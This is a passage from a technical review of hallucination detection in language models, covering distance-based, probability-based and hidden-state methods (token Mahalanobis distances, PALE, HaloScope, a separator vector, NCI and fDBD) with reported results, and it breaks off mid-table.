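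Translation research gave more direct evidence about unfamiliar prompts. Wang and Sennrich tested their medical translation system on medical texts and on texts from law, computing, subtitles and the Koran. They counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but its content was unrelated to the source. For example, a line from the Koran about not listening to deniers became "Do not drive or use machines". Human raters found hallucinations in 1–2% of the medical translations and 33–35% of the non-medical ones.

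That output would be normal in a medicine leaflet, so an unfamiliar prompt can produce a very familiar answer. Wang and Sennrich trace this partly to exposure bias. During training, the system predicts each word from the correct preceding words, but in use it continues from its own output, including any mistakes. They compared the probabilities it gave to correct translations with those it gave to random medical sentences of the same length. On unfamiliar texts, the correct translation was clearly more probable only for the first few words. After that the two were about equally probable, so the system was unlikely to recover from a bad start. On medical texts, the early difference was much larger, which made a bad start less likely.

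The training method and the search for a translation also affected how often the system hallucinated on texts from the same unfamiliar domains. Further training that scored whole translations instead of single words cut the hallucination rate from 35% to 29% in one version of the system and from 33% to 26% in another. In the second version, without the further training, a wider search for the most probable translation raised the rate from 27% to 39%.

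Even a perfect domain detector would be a crude hallucination detector for this system. Suppose half the inputs are medical, and the system hallucinates on 1% of those and 33% of the rest. Flagging every non-medical input would catch 97% of the hallucinations, but two thirds of the flagged translations would not be hallucinations. The AUROC would be 0.78 over all inputs and 0.5 within each group.

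### Distance and the quality of an answer

Ren and colleagues tested how far this limitation applies to real distance scores. They used the BBC summarizer and an English-French translation system, both of which have an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. They averaged the final-layer hidden states over all tokens to get one vector for the input and one for the output:

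$$z = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} h_i, \qquad w = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} g_i$$

Here $h_i$ are the encoder's states for the $L$ input tokens and $g_i$ are the decoder's states for the $T$ output tokens. The score is the relative Mahalanobis distance, with a single Gaussian for the normal data instead of one per class. For the summarizer's input score, the normal data are 10,000 BBC articles and the background is 10,000 general web documents. The output score is computed the same way, with the reference summaries of the BBC articles as normal data and the model's own summaries of web documents as background.

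The table shows each score's AUROC for separating other documents from BBC articles. Perplexity, a standard measure of low model confidence, rises as the average log-probability of the output tokens falls.

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | 38 news outlets | Reddit stories | Casual dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Plain distance, input | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
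| Relative distance, input | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Relative distance, output | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

Distance is clearly better than perplexity at recognizing a new kind of document. To see whether distance also predicts bad output, Ren and colleagues had people rate 100 summaries from each of four collections on a scale of 1 to 5. For translations they used BLEURT, an automatic measure of quality. They then computed Kendall's $\tau$, which compares the order of two lists. A value of 1 means the lists order every pair of items the same way, and 0 means no relation. The signs in the next table are set so that a positive value means quality falls as the score rises.

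| Score | Summaries, BBC only | Summaries, all four collections | Translations, in-domain | Translations, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Relative distance, input | 0.015 | 0.336 | 0.147 | 0.195 |
| Relative distance, output | 0.053 | 0.385 | 0.086 | 0.170 |
| Perplexity and output distance | 0.250 | 0.415 | 0.323 | 0.356 |

Among BBC articles, distance was almost unrelated to summary quality. With 100 summaries, $\tau$ has a standard error of about 0.07 under chance alone, so neither 0.015 nor 0.053 is distinguishable from zero. The relation appears when the collections are mixed, which suggests that distance mostly identifies the kind of document and that the summarizer does worse on unfamiliar kinds. For translation, distance was also somewhat related to quality within the training domain, but at most half as strongly as perplexity was.

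Perplexity had the opposite weakness. Its $\tau$ fell from 0.256 on BBC articles to 0.068 on casual dialogues, where a warning would be most useful. That explains why adding the two scores' percentile ranks worked better on mixed data than either score alone.

By this distance, legal texts were more normal than the translator's own in-domain test data, with an AUROC of 0.389 on the input side. This apparent failure counts in the distance's favour, because the legal texts shared much of their vocabulary with the training data and the system translated them well.

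These results are about quality in general. A summary can get a low rating because it repeats itself or misses the point, even if everything in it is true.

### Errors without a change of distribution

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a model can be bound to make errors even if its training data contain no falsehoods and its prompts come from the same distribution as in training. Their proof relates writing an answer to the simpler task of judging whether a given answer is valid. They test this judgment on a mixture of half valid answers and half random errors, and treat the model as accepting an answer if its probability exceeds a certain threshold. For a prompt $c$ with valid answers $V_c$ and erroneous answers $E_c$, the theorem is

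$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{\max_c |V_c|}{\min_c |E_c|} - \delta$$

The left side is the rate at which the model generates errors, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the rate at which it misjudges whether answers are valid ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The fraction is small when wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones. The last term, $\delta$, measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and ordinary pretraining tends to make it small. A model that often cannot tell valid answers from errors must therefore also generate errors.

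Birthdays are a good example, because nothing about a name reveals the date. Suppose a model trains on $N$ examples of such facts, and a share $sr$ of them concern a question that appears only once. With probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \ge sr - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

With 100 million examples, 364 wrong dates for each person, a singleton share of 20% and perfect calibration, the error rate is at least 18%. The singleton share matters because the number of facts seen once is a good estimate of how much remains unseen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

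The theorem applies to base models, before any further training. After that training, a model can avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this answer by giving it no credit.

This shows that hallucination does not require a change of distribution, but it is weaker evidence against deviation detectors. A question about an unknown person comes from the same distribution as one about a celebrity, but the name may still be rare enough to produce an unusual hidden state that a detector could flag.

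Kalai and colleagues list unfamiliar prompts among the causes of error, such as the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. They are less inclined to blame unfamiliarity when a model miscounts the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and found one. Because both models were given the same question, they think the errors are better explained by DeepSeek-V3 being a poor model for this task.

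Falsehoods in the training data are harder for a deviation detector to catch. Base models can reproduce common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, although later training removes some of them. If thousands of web pages repeat a myth, both the question and the false answer are familiar, so there is no obvious reason for the prompt or the hidden states to look unusual, or for the model to be weakly committed to its answer.

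### Known and unknown names

Language models do compute a signal for unfamiliar names. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2, a family of small open models, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then analysed the hidden state at the last token of each name with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

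$$h \approx b + \sum_j a_j(h)\, d_j$$

Most of the weights $a_j$ are zero for any given input. The score for each direction $d_j$ was the share of unknown names that activated it minus the share of known names that did. The best directions separated unknown names from known ones for all four kinds of entity, and the clearest were in the middle layers. One of these directions responded to "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

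Ferrando and colleagues also changed the hidden states by adding a multiple of one direction. Adding the "unknown" direction made the smaller chat model refuse to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the "known" direction made it invent facts about a fictional player it had otherwise declined to discuss. These were drastic interventions, since the added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states themselves. Refusals also became much rarer when they removed the "unknown" direction from the model's weights, which is better evidence that the model normally uses the signal. The effects were weaker in the two larger models they tested.

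This supports a narrower version of the claim about unfamiliar prompts, in which only the name needs to be unfamiliar. But the signal appears at the name, before the model has written any of its answer, so it is the same whether the model goes on to say that Obama was born in Honolulu or, wrongly, in Chicago.

### False answers built on familiar associations

Cheang and colleagues had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 sentences about facts from Wikidata, then sorted the false answers by how much they depended on the subject. They blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the false answer associated. One example is "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace, since texts about him often mention the city. (They also give "Obama studied in Chicago" as a correct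 answer based on the same association, but this is false, as he taught there.) They called the remaining false answers unassociated, such as "Portland" as the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, about whom the model has learned nothing.

LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated falsehoods and 7,381 unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues compared the layer-25 hidden states at the last token of the prompt, from which the model computes its answer. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was about 0.2 within the correct answers, about 0.2 within the associated falsehoods and about 0.5 within the unassociated falsehoods. On a plot, the correct answers and associated falsehoods largely overlapped, while the unassociated falsehoods formed a separate cluster.

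The falsehoods that can be distinguished from correct answers are more alike than the correct answers are. Images usually show the reverse pattern, with normal data forming compact clusters and unfamiliar inputs falling outside them. Cheang and colleagues explain that little information about the subject reaches the last token for these falsehoods, so the hidden state mostly reflects the wording that all such prompts share.

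They then tried to separate each kind of falsehood from correct answers. The table gives AUROCs, and its first three rows are for classifiers trained on 1,000 correct and 1,000 false answers.

| Signal | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
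| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

An associated falsehood about a popular subject therefore fits none of the three claims well. The prompt is familiar, the model commits to the false answer as strongly as it does to correct ones, and the hidden states differ only slightly from those for correct answers. A distance score would probably do no better than these classifiers, because it has no labelled falsehoods to learn from.

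The sorting method exaggerates the overlap somewhat. It classed a false answer as associated only if the answer depended on the subject more than the average correct answer did, but it put every correct answer in the correct group, however little the answer depended on the subject. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the attention results unsurprising, and they rely on the hidden states as independent evidence.

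Associated falsehoods, which are hard to detect, made up only 16% of LLaMA's false answers, but their share depended on how popular the subject was. For the least popular subjects, 1% of all answers were associated falsehoods and 94% were unassociated ones. For the most popular, the figures were 14% and 34%, so nearly three in ten false answers were associated falsehoods. A detector tested mostly on obscure names could therefore perform much better in tests than in everyday use.

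### Errors with high certainty

Models sometimes give false answers with high certainty to questions they can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected trivia questions that a model consistently answered correctly. They put each question in a new setting, such as a message from a child who wants help with a school project, and collected the ones the model then got wrong. They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, how far that probability exceeds the runner-up's, and semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning.

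Even with the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones on each measure, between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers fell on the certain side. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, and about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had one of at least 0.9. Errors from a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters had no less certainty than those from one with 9 billion.

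Mistral's high-certainty errors weren't just noise. When certainty was measured by token probability, these errors overlapped by 28% between two different settings on one set of trivia questions, while random selections of the model's errors overlapped by 5%. However, the percentages cover only errors on questions that the model can answer, in settings meant to provoke mistakes, so they don't show how common such errors are in normal use. The unfamiliarity of the text added to the prompt may also contribute to some of the errors.

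*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls an error a semantic illusion if the model answers correctly when the question is rephrased, and a confabulation if the error recurs under every phrasing. The errors that Simhi and colleagues collected are close to semantic illusions.

A second paper from the same group, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), checked whether the correct knowledge was present by steering the models' hidden states towards factual answers. This removed up to 22% of the errors on questions the models had shown they could answer, and less than 8% of the errors on questions they could not. High-certainty errors despite knowledge occurred in 9% to 43% of cases. Classifiers trained on the hidden states of such errors were 1% to 5% better at reducing them than general-purpose methods, so the hidden states may contain some information about these errors that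 the usual measures of certainty do not capture.

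## How is distance from correct answers used to detect hallucinations?

If false answers have unusual hidden states, a detector can model the hidden states of correct answers and flag whatever lies far from them. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) built such a detector in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*. In tests by Vashurin and colleagues, earlier distance scores were worse at ranking generated text than trivial baselines.

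### From token distances to one score

The procedure needs a set of training prompts whose answers someone, or some program, can judge.

1. The model answers every training prompt.
2. Each answer gets a quality score $Q$. Its tokens join the reference set only if $Q$ exceeds a threshold. On five datasets with definite answers, the answer must match the reference answer exactly. On the others, $Q$ is AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency between two texts, and the threshold is 0.3.
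3. At each layer $\ell$, the detector computes the mean $\mu_\ell$ and covariance $\Sigma_\ell$ of the selected tokens' hidden states.
4. For a new answer of $T$ tokens, it computes every token's squared Mahalanobis distance at every layer and averages over the tokens:

$$U_\ell(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} (h_{\ell,i}-\mu_\ell)^\top \Sigma_\ell^{-1} (h_{\ell,i}-\mu_\ell)$$

5. A linear regression combines the layer averages into one score, with $-Q$ as its target, so a high score predicts a bad answer.

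Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so a forty-token answer gives 1,280 distances, which averaging over tokens reduces to 32. Those 32 averages tend to rise and fall together, which makes a regression overfit, so Vazhentsev and colleagues first compress them to ten principal components. They fit the means and covariances on one part of the training answers and the regression on the other. This split is sensible because a Gaussian lies closer to the answers it was fitted to than to new ones. Afterwards they re-estimate the means and covariances from all the training answers.

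Vazhentsev and colleagues also test the relative distance, with a background Gaussian fitted to everything the model generates for prompts from a general dataset. There are two ways to include sequence probability, the probability the model gives to its whole answer. One adds it to the regression as an input. The other, a hybrid, ranks an answer by sequence probability alone if its distance-based score is low, and otherwise by a weighted sum of its ranks on the two scores.

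Earlier detectors averaged the token vectors first and then measured a single distance, as Ren and colleagues did with summaries. The order matters. Take the two-dimensional Gaussian from the earlier example, with mean (0, 0) and variances 4 and 0.25. Tokens at (0, 2) and (0, −2) each have a squared distance of 16, but their average is the mean itself, at distance 0. For a fixed mean and covariance,

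$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i} D^2(h_i) = D^2(\bar h) + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i} (h_i-\bar h)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h_i-\bar h)$$

where $\bar h$ is the answer's average vector. Averaging first loses the second term, the spread of the tokens around their own average. The comparison isn't exact, because a whole-answer detector fits its own covariance to averaged vectors, but unusual tokens can still cancel out. Token distances have a weakness of their own in long answers, where a single wrong date contributes only one term to the average.

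### Why the reference set is correct answers

A language model's pretraining data are rarely available as a reference set. Vazhentsev and colleagues add that even if the data were public, the model would perform unevenly on them, and poorly on some tasks. Closeness to the training data would therefore be a weak indicator of whether an answer is good.

When correct answers are the reference, a large distance means that a token is unlike the tokens in answers judged good. To test whether selecting correct answers matters, Vazhentsev and colleagues also fitted the Gaussians to all the training answers, right and wrong, and got consistently worse results. The difference was largest, at 0.2 to 0.3 PRR, on MedQUAD, a set of medical questions, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

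The exact threshold made little difference on most datasets, but on MedQUAD, 0.3 was clearly better than the alternatives. A threshold of 0.1 let wrong answers into the reference set, and one of 0.8 excluded some correct ones.

### Tests on eleven datasets

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on three summarization datasets and eight sets of questions, from trivia to school arithmetic. They trained on 408 to 5,000 answers per dataset and computed PRR on up to 2,000 others.

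Whole-answer distances mostly gave a PRR close to or below zero, no better than withholding answers at random, and using an inner layer didn't help. They did better on GSM8k, the arithmetic dataset, but sequence probability still beat them there. Token distances beat whole-answer distances on every dataset except SamSum, a collection of chat dialogues to summarize, where all the distances performed about equally. Token distances usually worked best at middle layers, although the last layer was best for Gemma on SamSum and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

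The table gives the PRR of the supervised scores for Llama on six of the datasets. SAPLMA is an older detector, a small neural network trained on labelled hidden states. The quality measure is accuracy for GSM8k and MMLU, and AlignScore for the rest.

| Score | XSum | CNN | MedQUAD | TriviaQA | GSM8k | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | −0.128 | 0.096 | 0.356 | 0.687 | 0.380 | 0.405 |
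| SAPLMA | 0.129 | 0.179 | 0.490 | 0.522 | 0.598 | 0.481 |
| Relative distances | 0.181 | −0.004 | 0.559 | 0.394 | 0.606 | 0.504 |
| Relative distances and probability | 0.179 | 0.016 | 0.575 | 0.702 | 0.642 | 0.816 |
| Hybrid | 0.187 | 0.048 | 0.506 | 0.646 | 0.592 | 0.609 |

Distance helps most where probability predicts answer quality poorly. On XSum, a set of BBC articles, withholding the least probable summaries was worse than withholding summaries at random, while using the distances was modestly better than random. On TriviaQA, the distances were much weaker than probability, and combining the two gained only 0.015 over probability alone. On MMLU, the combination was far better than either part. No distance-based version worked on CNN articles when AlignScore was the measure of quality, whereas perplexity, which needs no labels, reached 0.242.

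Across all the datasets, the regression on relative distances and probability had the best mean rank of fourteen methods for Llama, at 2.94. SAPLMA, the best of the older methods, had 5.50, and sequence probability had 7.81. For Gemma, the figures were 3.31, 5.19 and 8.81, in the same order. Mean ranks don't show how large the differences are, and these count five datasets twice because Vazhentsev and colleagues graded the answers with two measures of quality. Those five include XSum and PubMedQA, where sequence probability did worst for Llama. For Llama, the regression beat sequence probability in 12 of 16 direct comparisons and lost on CoQA and SciQ, two sets of questions with short answers.

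Subtracting the background distance can improve detection substantially, but it can also make it worse. For Gemma on MedQUAD, with answers graded by word overlap with a reference, the regression's PRR rose from −0.357 with plain distances to 0.610 with relative ones. For Gemma's arithmetic answers, it fell from 0.682 to 0.550.

### New datasets, single claims and cost

A regression trained on one dataset may learn patterns specific to that dataset. Vazhentsev and colleagues therefore trained the supervised scores on 400 answers from each of ten datasets and tested them on the eleventh. They did this with Llama for five different test datasets. The mean ranks compare eight methods and include a second quality measure for SamSum and MedQUAD.

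| Score | SamSum | MedQUAD | TruthfulQA | SciQ | MMLU | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.218 | 0.356 | 0.277 | 0.582 | 0.405 | 2.29 |
| SAPLMA | 0.075 | 0.129 | 0.009 | 0.091 | −0.097 | 7.00 |
| Relative distances and probability | 0.314 | 0.304 | 0.122 | 0.598 | 0.681 | 3.00 |
| Hybrid | 0.229 | 0.355 | 0.283 | 0.644 | 0.770 | 1.71 |

The combined regression, the best method on familiar datasets, did worse than plain sequence probability. On TruthfulQA its PRR dropped from 0.353 to 0.122. The hybrid stayed ahead, but its results on SamSum, MedQUAD and TruthfulQA were almost the same as sequence probability's, probably because it relies on probability for much of its ranking. The hybrid's main gains were on SciQ and MMLU. The MMLU result is striking because the other ten datasets contain no multiple-choice questions.

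Distances also help somewhat in checking individual claims in a long text. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested this with Mistral 7B, counting false claims as positives. The regression on relative distances had an AUROC of 0.647, slightly above the 0.620 for the probability of the claim. CCP, a more refined probability score, did better than both, at 0.716. The hybrid reached 0.750, so distance added about 3 points to the best score that didn't use it. SAPLMA was no better than chance, at 0.489.

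The method adds little computing time. The hybrid added 5.3% to the time Llama needs to write its answers, and the combined regression added 7.6%, while methods that generate several answers and compare them added between 315% and 700%. Training needs fairly few judged answers, since on most datasets 200 to 500 gave results only slightly below those from the full training set. Vazhentsev and colleagues lacked the computing resources to test much larger models, such as the 70-billion-parameter Llama, so the results may not carry over to them.

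### A second reference set for false answers

Distance from correct answers is a poor signal if correct answers vary more than false ones. Cheang and colleagues found this pattern for one kind of false answer, those a model gives about people it has learned nothing about. Suppose that along one direction correct answers have mean 0 and variance 4, and false answers have mean 1 and variance 0.25. If squared distance from the correct mean is divided by the variance of correct answers, a false answer at 1 has a distance of only 0.25, while a correct answer at −2 has a distance of 1. A detector that models only correct answers therefore gives the correct answer a higher hallucination score.

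Modelling the false answers as well solves the problem. The squared distance from the false group is 0 for the false answer at 1 and 36 for the correct answer at −2. Each answer is closer to its own group. If both groups are Gaussian, the difference between the two squared distances ranks answers in the same order as the ratio of their probabilities under the two groups, which is the best possible ranking.

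Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation*, use this idea in a method called PALE, which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. Instead of collecting human labels, they have Claude write a true answer and several false ones to each training question, and a further prompt selects the most convincing false answer. The model under study then processes each question with its answer, and its hidden states give one vector per pair. PALE fits a Gaussian to each group, keeping only the five directions with the most variance, and computes the Contrastive Mahalanobis Score:

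$$\delta(z) = D_{\text{false}}(z) - D_{\text{true}}(z)$$

By this formula, a high value means the answer is closer to the true group. The paper's explanation of the threshold reverses this, apparently by mistake.

On TruthfulQA, using both true and false answers raised the AUROC by an average of 11.7% over using true answers alone and 39.0% over using false answers alone, so true answers provided most of the benefit. The score also beat an ordinary classifier trained on the same examples on all four datasets that Li and colleagues tried. They attribute this to the classifier overfitting.

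Claude writes the false answers on request, so they may differ from the mistakes a model makes by itself, and they may share a style unrelated to their being false. The detector also transferred unevenly between datasets. In Li and colleagues' results for a Llama model, the AUROC averages 0.74 when the training and test questions come from the same dataset and 0.69 when they don't. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, it was 0.58 at best and 0.47 after training on TruthfulQA. A much older method, which compares the wording of several sampled answers, reached 0.74 on CoQA.

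### Finding the false answers without labels

An earlier method used the model's own answers and didn't require anyone to label them for training. Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, start from a mixture of true and false answers, such as a deployed model accumulates in use. They subtract the average vector, find the directions $v_j$ in which the answers vary most, and give each answer a score:

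$$\zeta_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sigma_j \,\langle f_i, v_j\rangle^2$$

Here $f_i$ is the centred hidden state at the answer's last token, and the singular value $\sigma_j$ is proportional to the standard deviation along direction $j$. Du and colleagues assume that most answers are true and that the false ones lie farther from the mean along these few directions.

HaloScope's score is close to the opposite of a Mahalanobis distance, which divides by the variance. In the two-dimensional example, (0, 2) is more unusual than (3, 0) by Mahalanobis distance, but HaloScope's score with $k=2$, leaving out a constant factor, is 9 for (3, 0) and 1 for (0, 2). The score can only work if the difference between true and false answers is among the largest sources of variation, ahead of topic and style.

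A threshold on $\zeta$ then splits the answers into a supposedly false group and a supposedly true one, and Du and colleagues train a small neural network to tell the two groups apart. This network gives the final classification, and it did better than $\zeta$ on all four of their datasets. For Llama 2 7B on TruthfulQA, its AUROC was 0.786, compared with 0.810 for a network trained on real labels. The method still uses 100 labelled answers to choose the layer, the threshold and $k$.

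In its main result, PALE outperforms HaloScope by 6.55 points on TruthfulQA, averaged over three models. Both papers tested OPT 6.7B, an older open model, on the same four datasets, so their published AUROCs for that model can be compared.

| Detector and source | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloScope, from Du and colleagues | 0.732 | 0.724 | 0.776 | 0.810 |
| HaloScope, rerun by Li and colleagues | 0.678 | 0.654 | 0.672 | 0.724 |
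| PALE | 0.742 | 0.743 | 0.786 | 0.815 |

PALE scores 6 to 11 points higher than the rerun of HaloScope, but at most 2 points higher than HaloScope's original figures. HaloScope's original score on TruthfulQA with the larger OPT 13B is 0.824, well above PALE's 0.753. The papers may have held out different test questions, and small changes in settings can matter, but the evidence that PALE is better than HaloScope is weak.

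### Moving the representations apart

All of these detectors take the hidden states as they are. Park, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, change them first. Once the model has finished its answer, they run the question and answer through it again and add a learned vector $v$ to the hidden state of every token at one layer:

$$h^{(\ell)} \leftarrow h^{(\ell)} + \lambda v$$

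The later layers process the altered states as usual. The vector, which they call the Truthfulness Separator Vector, has one number per latent dimension, about 4,000 for Llama 3.1 8B, and the model's own weights stay the same. The detector takes the last token's final-layer state, scales it to unit length to get $r$, and compares it with a typical direction for each group, $\mu_{\text{true}}$ and $\mu_{\text{false}}$:

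$$S = \frac{e^{\kappa \mu_{\text{true}}^\top r}}{e^{\kappa \mu_{\text{true}}^\top r} + e^{\kappa \mu_{\text{false}}^\top r}}$$

A high $S$ means the answer is probably true, and $\kappa$ sets how sharply the score changes between the groups. Training adjusts $v$ so that labelled true and false answers form two tight, separate clusters.

That training begins with only 32 labelled answers for TruthfulQA, or 64 for each of the other datasets. Park and colleagues then guess labels for unlabelled answers, requiring the share of false ones to match that in the labelled set. They keep the 128 most confident guesses and train again. Of the guesses they kept, 95% were right on TruthfulQA and 89% on TriviaQA. They use another 100 labelled answers for validation. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B.

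| Detector | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group directions without the vector | 0.522 | 0.508 | 0.541 | 0.508 |
| HaloScope | 0.706 | 0.762 | 0.761 | 0.627 |
| SAPLMA, all answers labelled | 0.782 | 0.837 | 0.773 | 0.628 |
| Separator vector | 0.842 | 0.840 | 0.858 | 0.761 |
| Separator vector, all answers labelled | 0.855 | 0.872 | 0.886 | 0.780 |

The first row is the most informative about distance. In the model's original final layer, classifying answers by their closeness to the average true or false answer was barely better than guessing, although SAPLMA's results show that the hidden states contained usable information. The choice of layer may be part of the problem, since the distances of Vazhentsev and colleagues and the scores of HaloScope and PALE all tended to work best in the middle of the network. Still, adding one vector at an early or middle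 layer raised the AUROC by 20 to 30 points, even without guessed labels.

The vector also transferred fairly well. When trained on TruthfulQA and tested on TriviaQA, it scored 0.798, compared with 0.840 when trained on TriviaQA. However, the vector, which used few labels, didn't always match SAPLMA trained with full labels. With Qwen 2.5 7B on TriviaQA, the vector scored 0.798 and SAPLMA scored 0.820.

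### Where supervision takes over

These methods need different amounts of labelling, but the tests of HaloScope, PALE and the separator vector all automatically labelled an answer as true if its BLEURT similarity to a reference answer was high enough. Their results therefore depend on how accurate those labels are.

| Method | Labels for training | Other labelled or generated data |
|---|---|---|
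| Average token distance | enough to discard wrong answers | none |
| Regression on distances | a quality score for every answer, right or wrong | none |
| HaloScope | none | 100 labelled answers to choose settings |
| PALE | none from people | true and false answers written by another model |
| Separator vector | 32 or 64 labelled answers | 100 labelled answers for validation, unlabelled answers |

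Only the average token distance is anomaly detection in the usual sense. It uses labels to remove wrong answers from the reference set, and after that a larger distance always counts against an answer. The regression that Vazhentsev and colleagues add also learns from wrong answers. If false answers lie closer to the mean at some layer, the regression can give that layer's distance a negative weight, so that a larger distance from correct answers counts in an answer's favor. This makes the score more accurate on familiar datasets, and it may be one reason the regression did worse on new ones.

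With the separator vector, distance from normal data has disappeared altogether. Dividing the top and bottom of $S$ by its numerator gives

$$S = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\kappa(\mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{false}})^\top r}}$$

which is a linear classifier that looks at a single direction. Any movement at right angles to that direction leaves the score unchanged, however unusual the result.

PALE compares an answer's distance from correct answers with its distance from false ones, so it can miss an anomalous answer that is far from both. In the one-dimensional example, an answer at 10 lies five standard deviations from the mean of the correct answers, and a detector that models only correct answers would flag it. But it lies eighteen standard deviations from the mean of the false answers, so PALE's contrastive score rates it as very likely to be true.

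## Can the output layer take the place of a reference set?

Detectors that measure distance from correct answers need a few hundred judged answers first. Liu and colleagues avoid this requirement by using the model's last layer, the language head, which training has already fitted to an enormous amount of text. The language head computes a logit for each token $v$ from the final hidden state $h$, $z_v = w_v^\top h + b_v$, just as an image classifier's last layer does for each class. It has far more options than an image classifier, with 128,256 tokens in Llama 3.2 3B.

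Liu and colleagues treat the choice of each new token as a classification and score it with two methods from image research, NCI and fDBD. Both scores rise with certainty, so a low score is a warning sign.

### Alignment with the chosen token

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (Liu and Qin, 2023) introduces NCI. Neural collapse appears when a classifier trains until it makes almost no errors on its training data. The vectors of each class gather around their class mean, and the direction from the average of all the training vectors to that mean aligns with the class's weight vector. The weight vector therefore shows where the class's cluster lies, so a detector can compare a new input with it instead of with stored examples.

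Let $\hat c$ be the token with the highest logit and $\mu$ the mean of the training representations. The score is

$$s_{\text{NCI}}(h) = \lVert w_{\hat c}\rVert \cos(w_{\hat c},\, h-\mu) = \frac{w_{\hat c}^\top (h-\mu)}{\lVert h-\mu\rVert}$$

The cosine measures how closely the centred hidden state aligns with the weight vector. Multiplying it by the length of $w_{\hat c}$ adjusts for classes with long weight vectors, whose clusters tend to be more spread out. On five ImageNet test collections, the product did better than the cosine alone by 0.3 to 2.2 AUROC points.

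The original detector also adds a multiple of the vector's length, because OOD images often have short vectors. That term raised the detector's average AUROC from 0.844 to 0.886 on an ImageNet ResNet-50 but made no difference on CIFAR-10. The language-model version omits this term.

### Distance to rival tokens

Liu and Qin (2023), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, measured how far a representation would have to move before the classifier changed its mind. For a rival class $c$, their estimate is

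$$\tilde D(h,c) = \frac{z_{\hat c}-z_c}{\lVert w_{\hat c}-w_c\rVert}$$

which is the distance from $h$ to the flat surface where $\hat c$ and $c$ have equal logits. The true distance can be larger, because some third class may have the highest logit at the nearest point on that surface. In Liu and Qin's tests, the estimate was off by less than 1.5%.

They also noticed that vectors far from the training mean tend to lie far from every boundary. An OOD image that is far out can therefore look as decisive as a normal image closer in. To compare inputs at the same distance from the mean, fDBD divides by that distance:

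$$s_{\text{fDBD}}(h) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{c\in K}\frac{\tilde D(h,c)}{\lVert h-\mu\rVert}$$

For images, $K$ contains every class except the predicted one. For language models, Liu and colleagues restrict $K$ to the $k$ most probable tokens other than the predicted one, because most of the vocabulary is irrelevant at any given step and would only add noise and computation.

On images, the output layer is a fairly good substitute for a reference set. NCI and fDBD use the output layer instead of the stored training vectors that nearest-neighbour distance needs, though they still use the training mean. In Liu and Qin's tests with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the average AUROC was 0.886 for NCI, 0.861 for fDBD and 0.826 for nearest-neighbour distance. On CIFAR-10, nearest-neighbour distance did best at 0.922, followed by NCI at 0.905 and fDBD at 0.894.

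### Three tokens in two dimensions

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, with weight vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The output layer adds no constants, and the training mean is (0, 0). The table gives both scores for two hidden states that make A the most likely token.

| | $h$ = (2, 1) | $h$ = (1.1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
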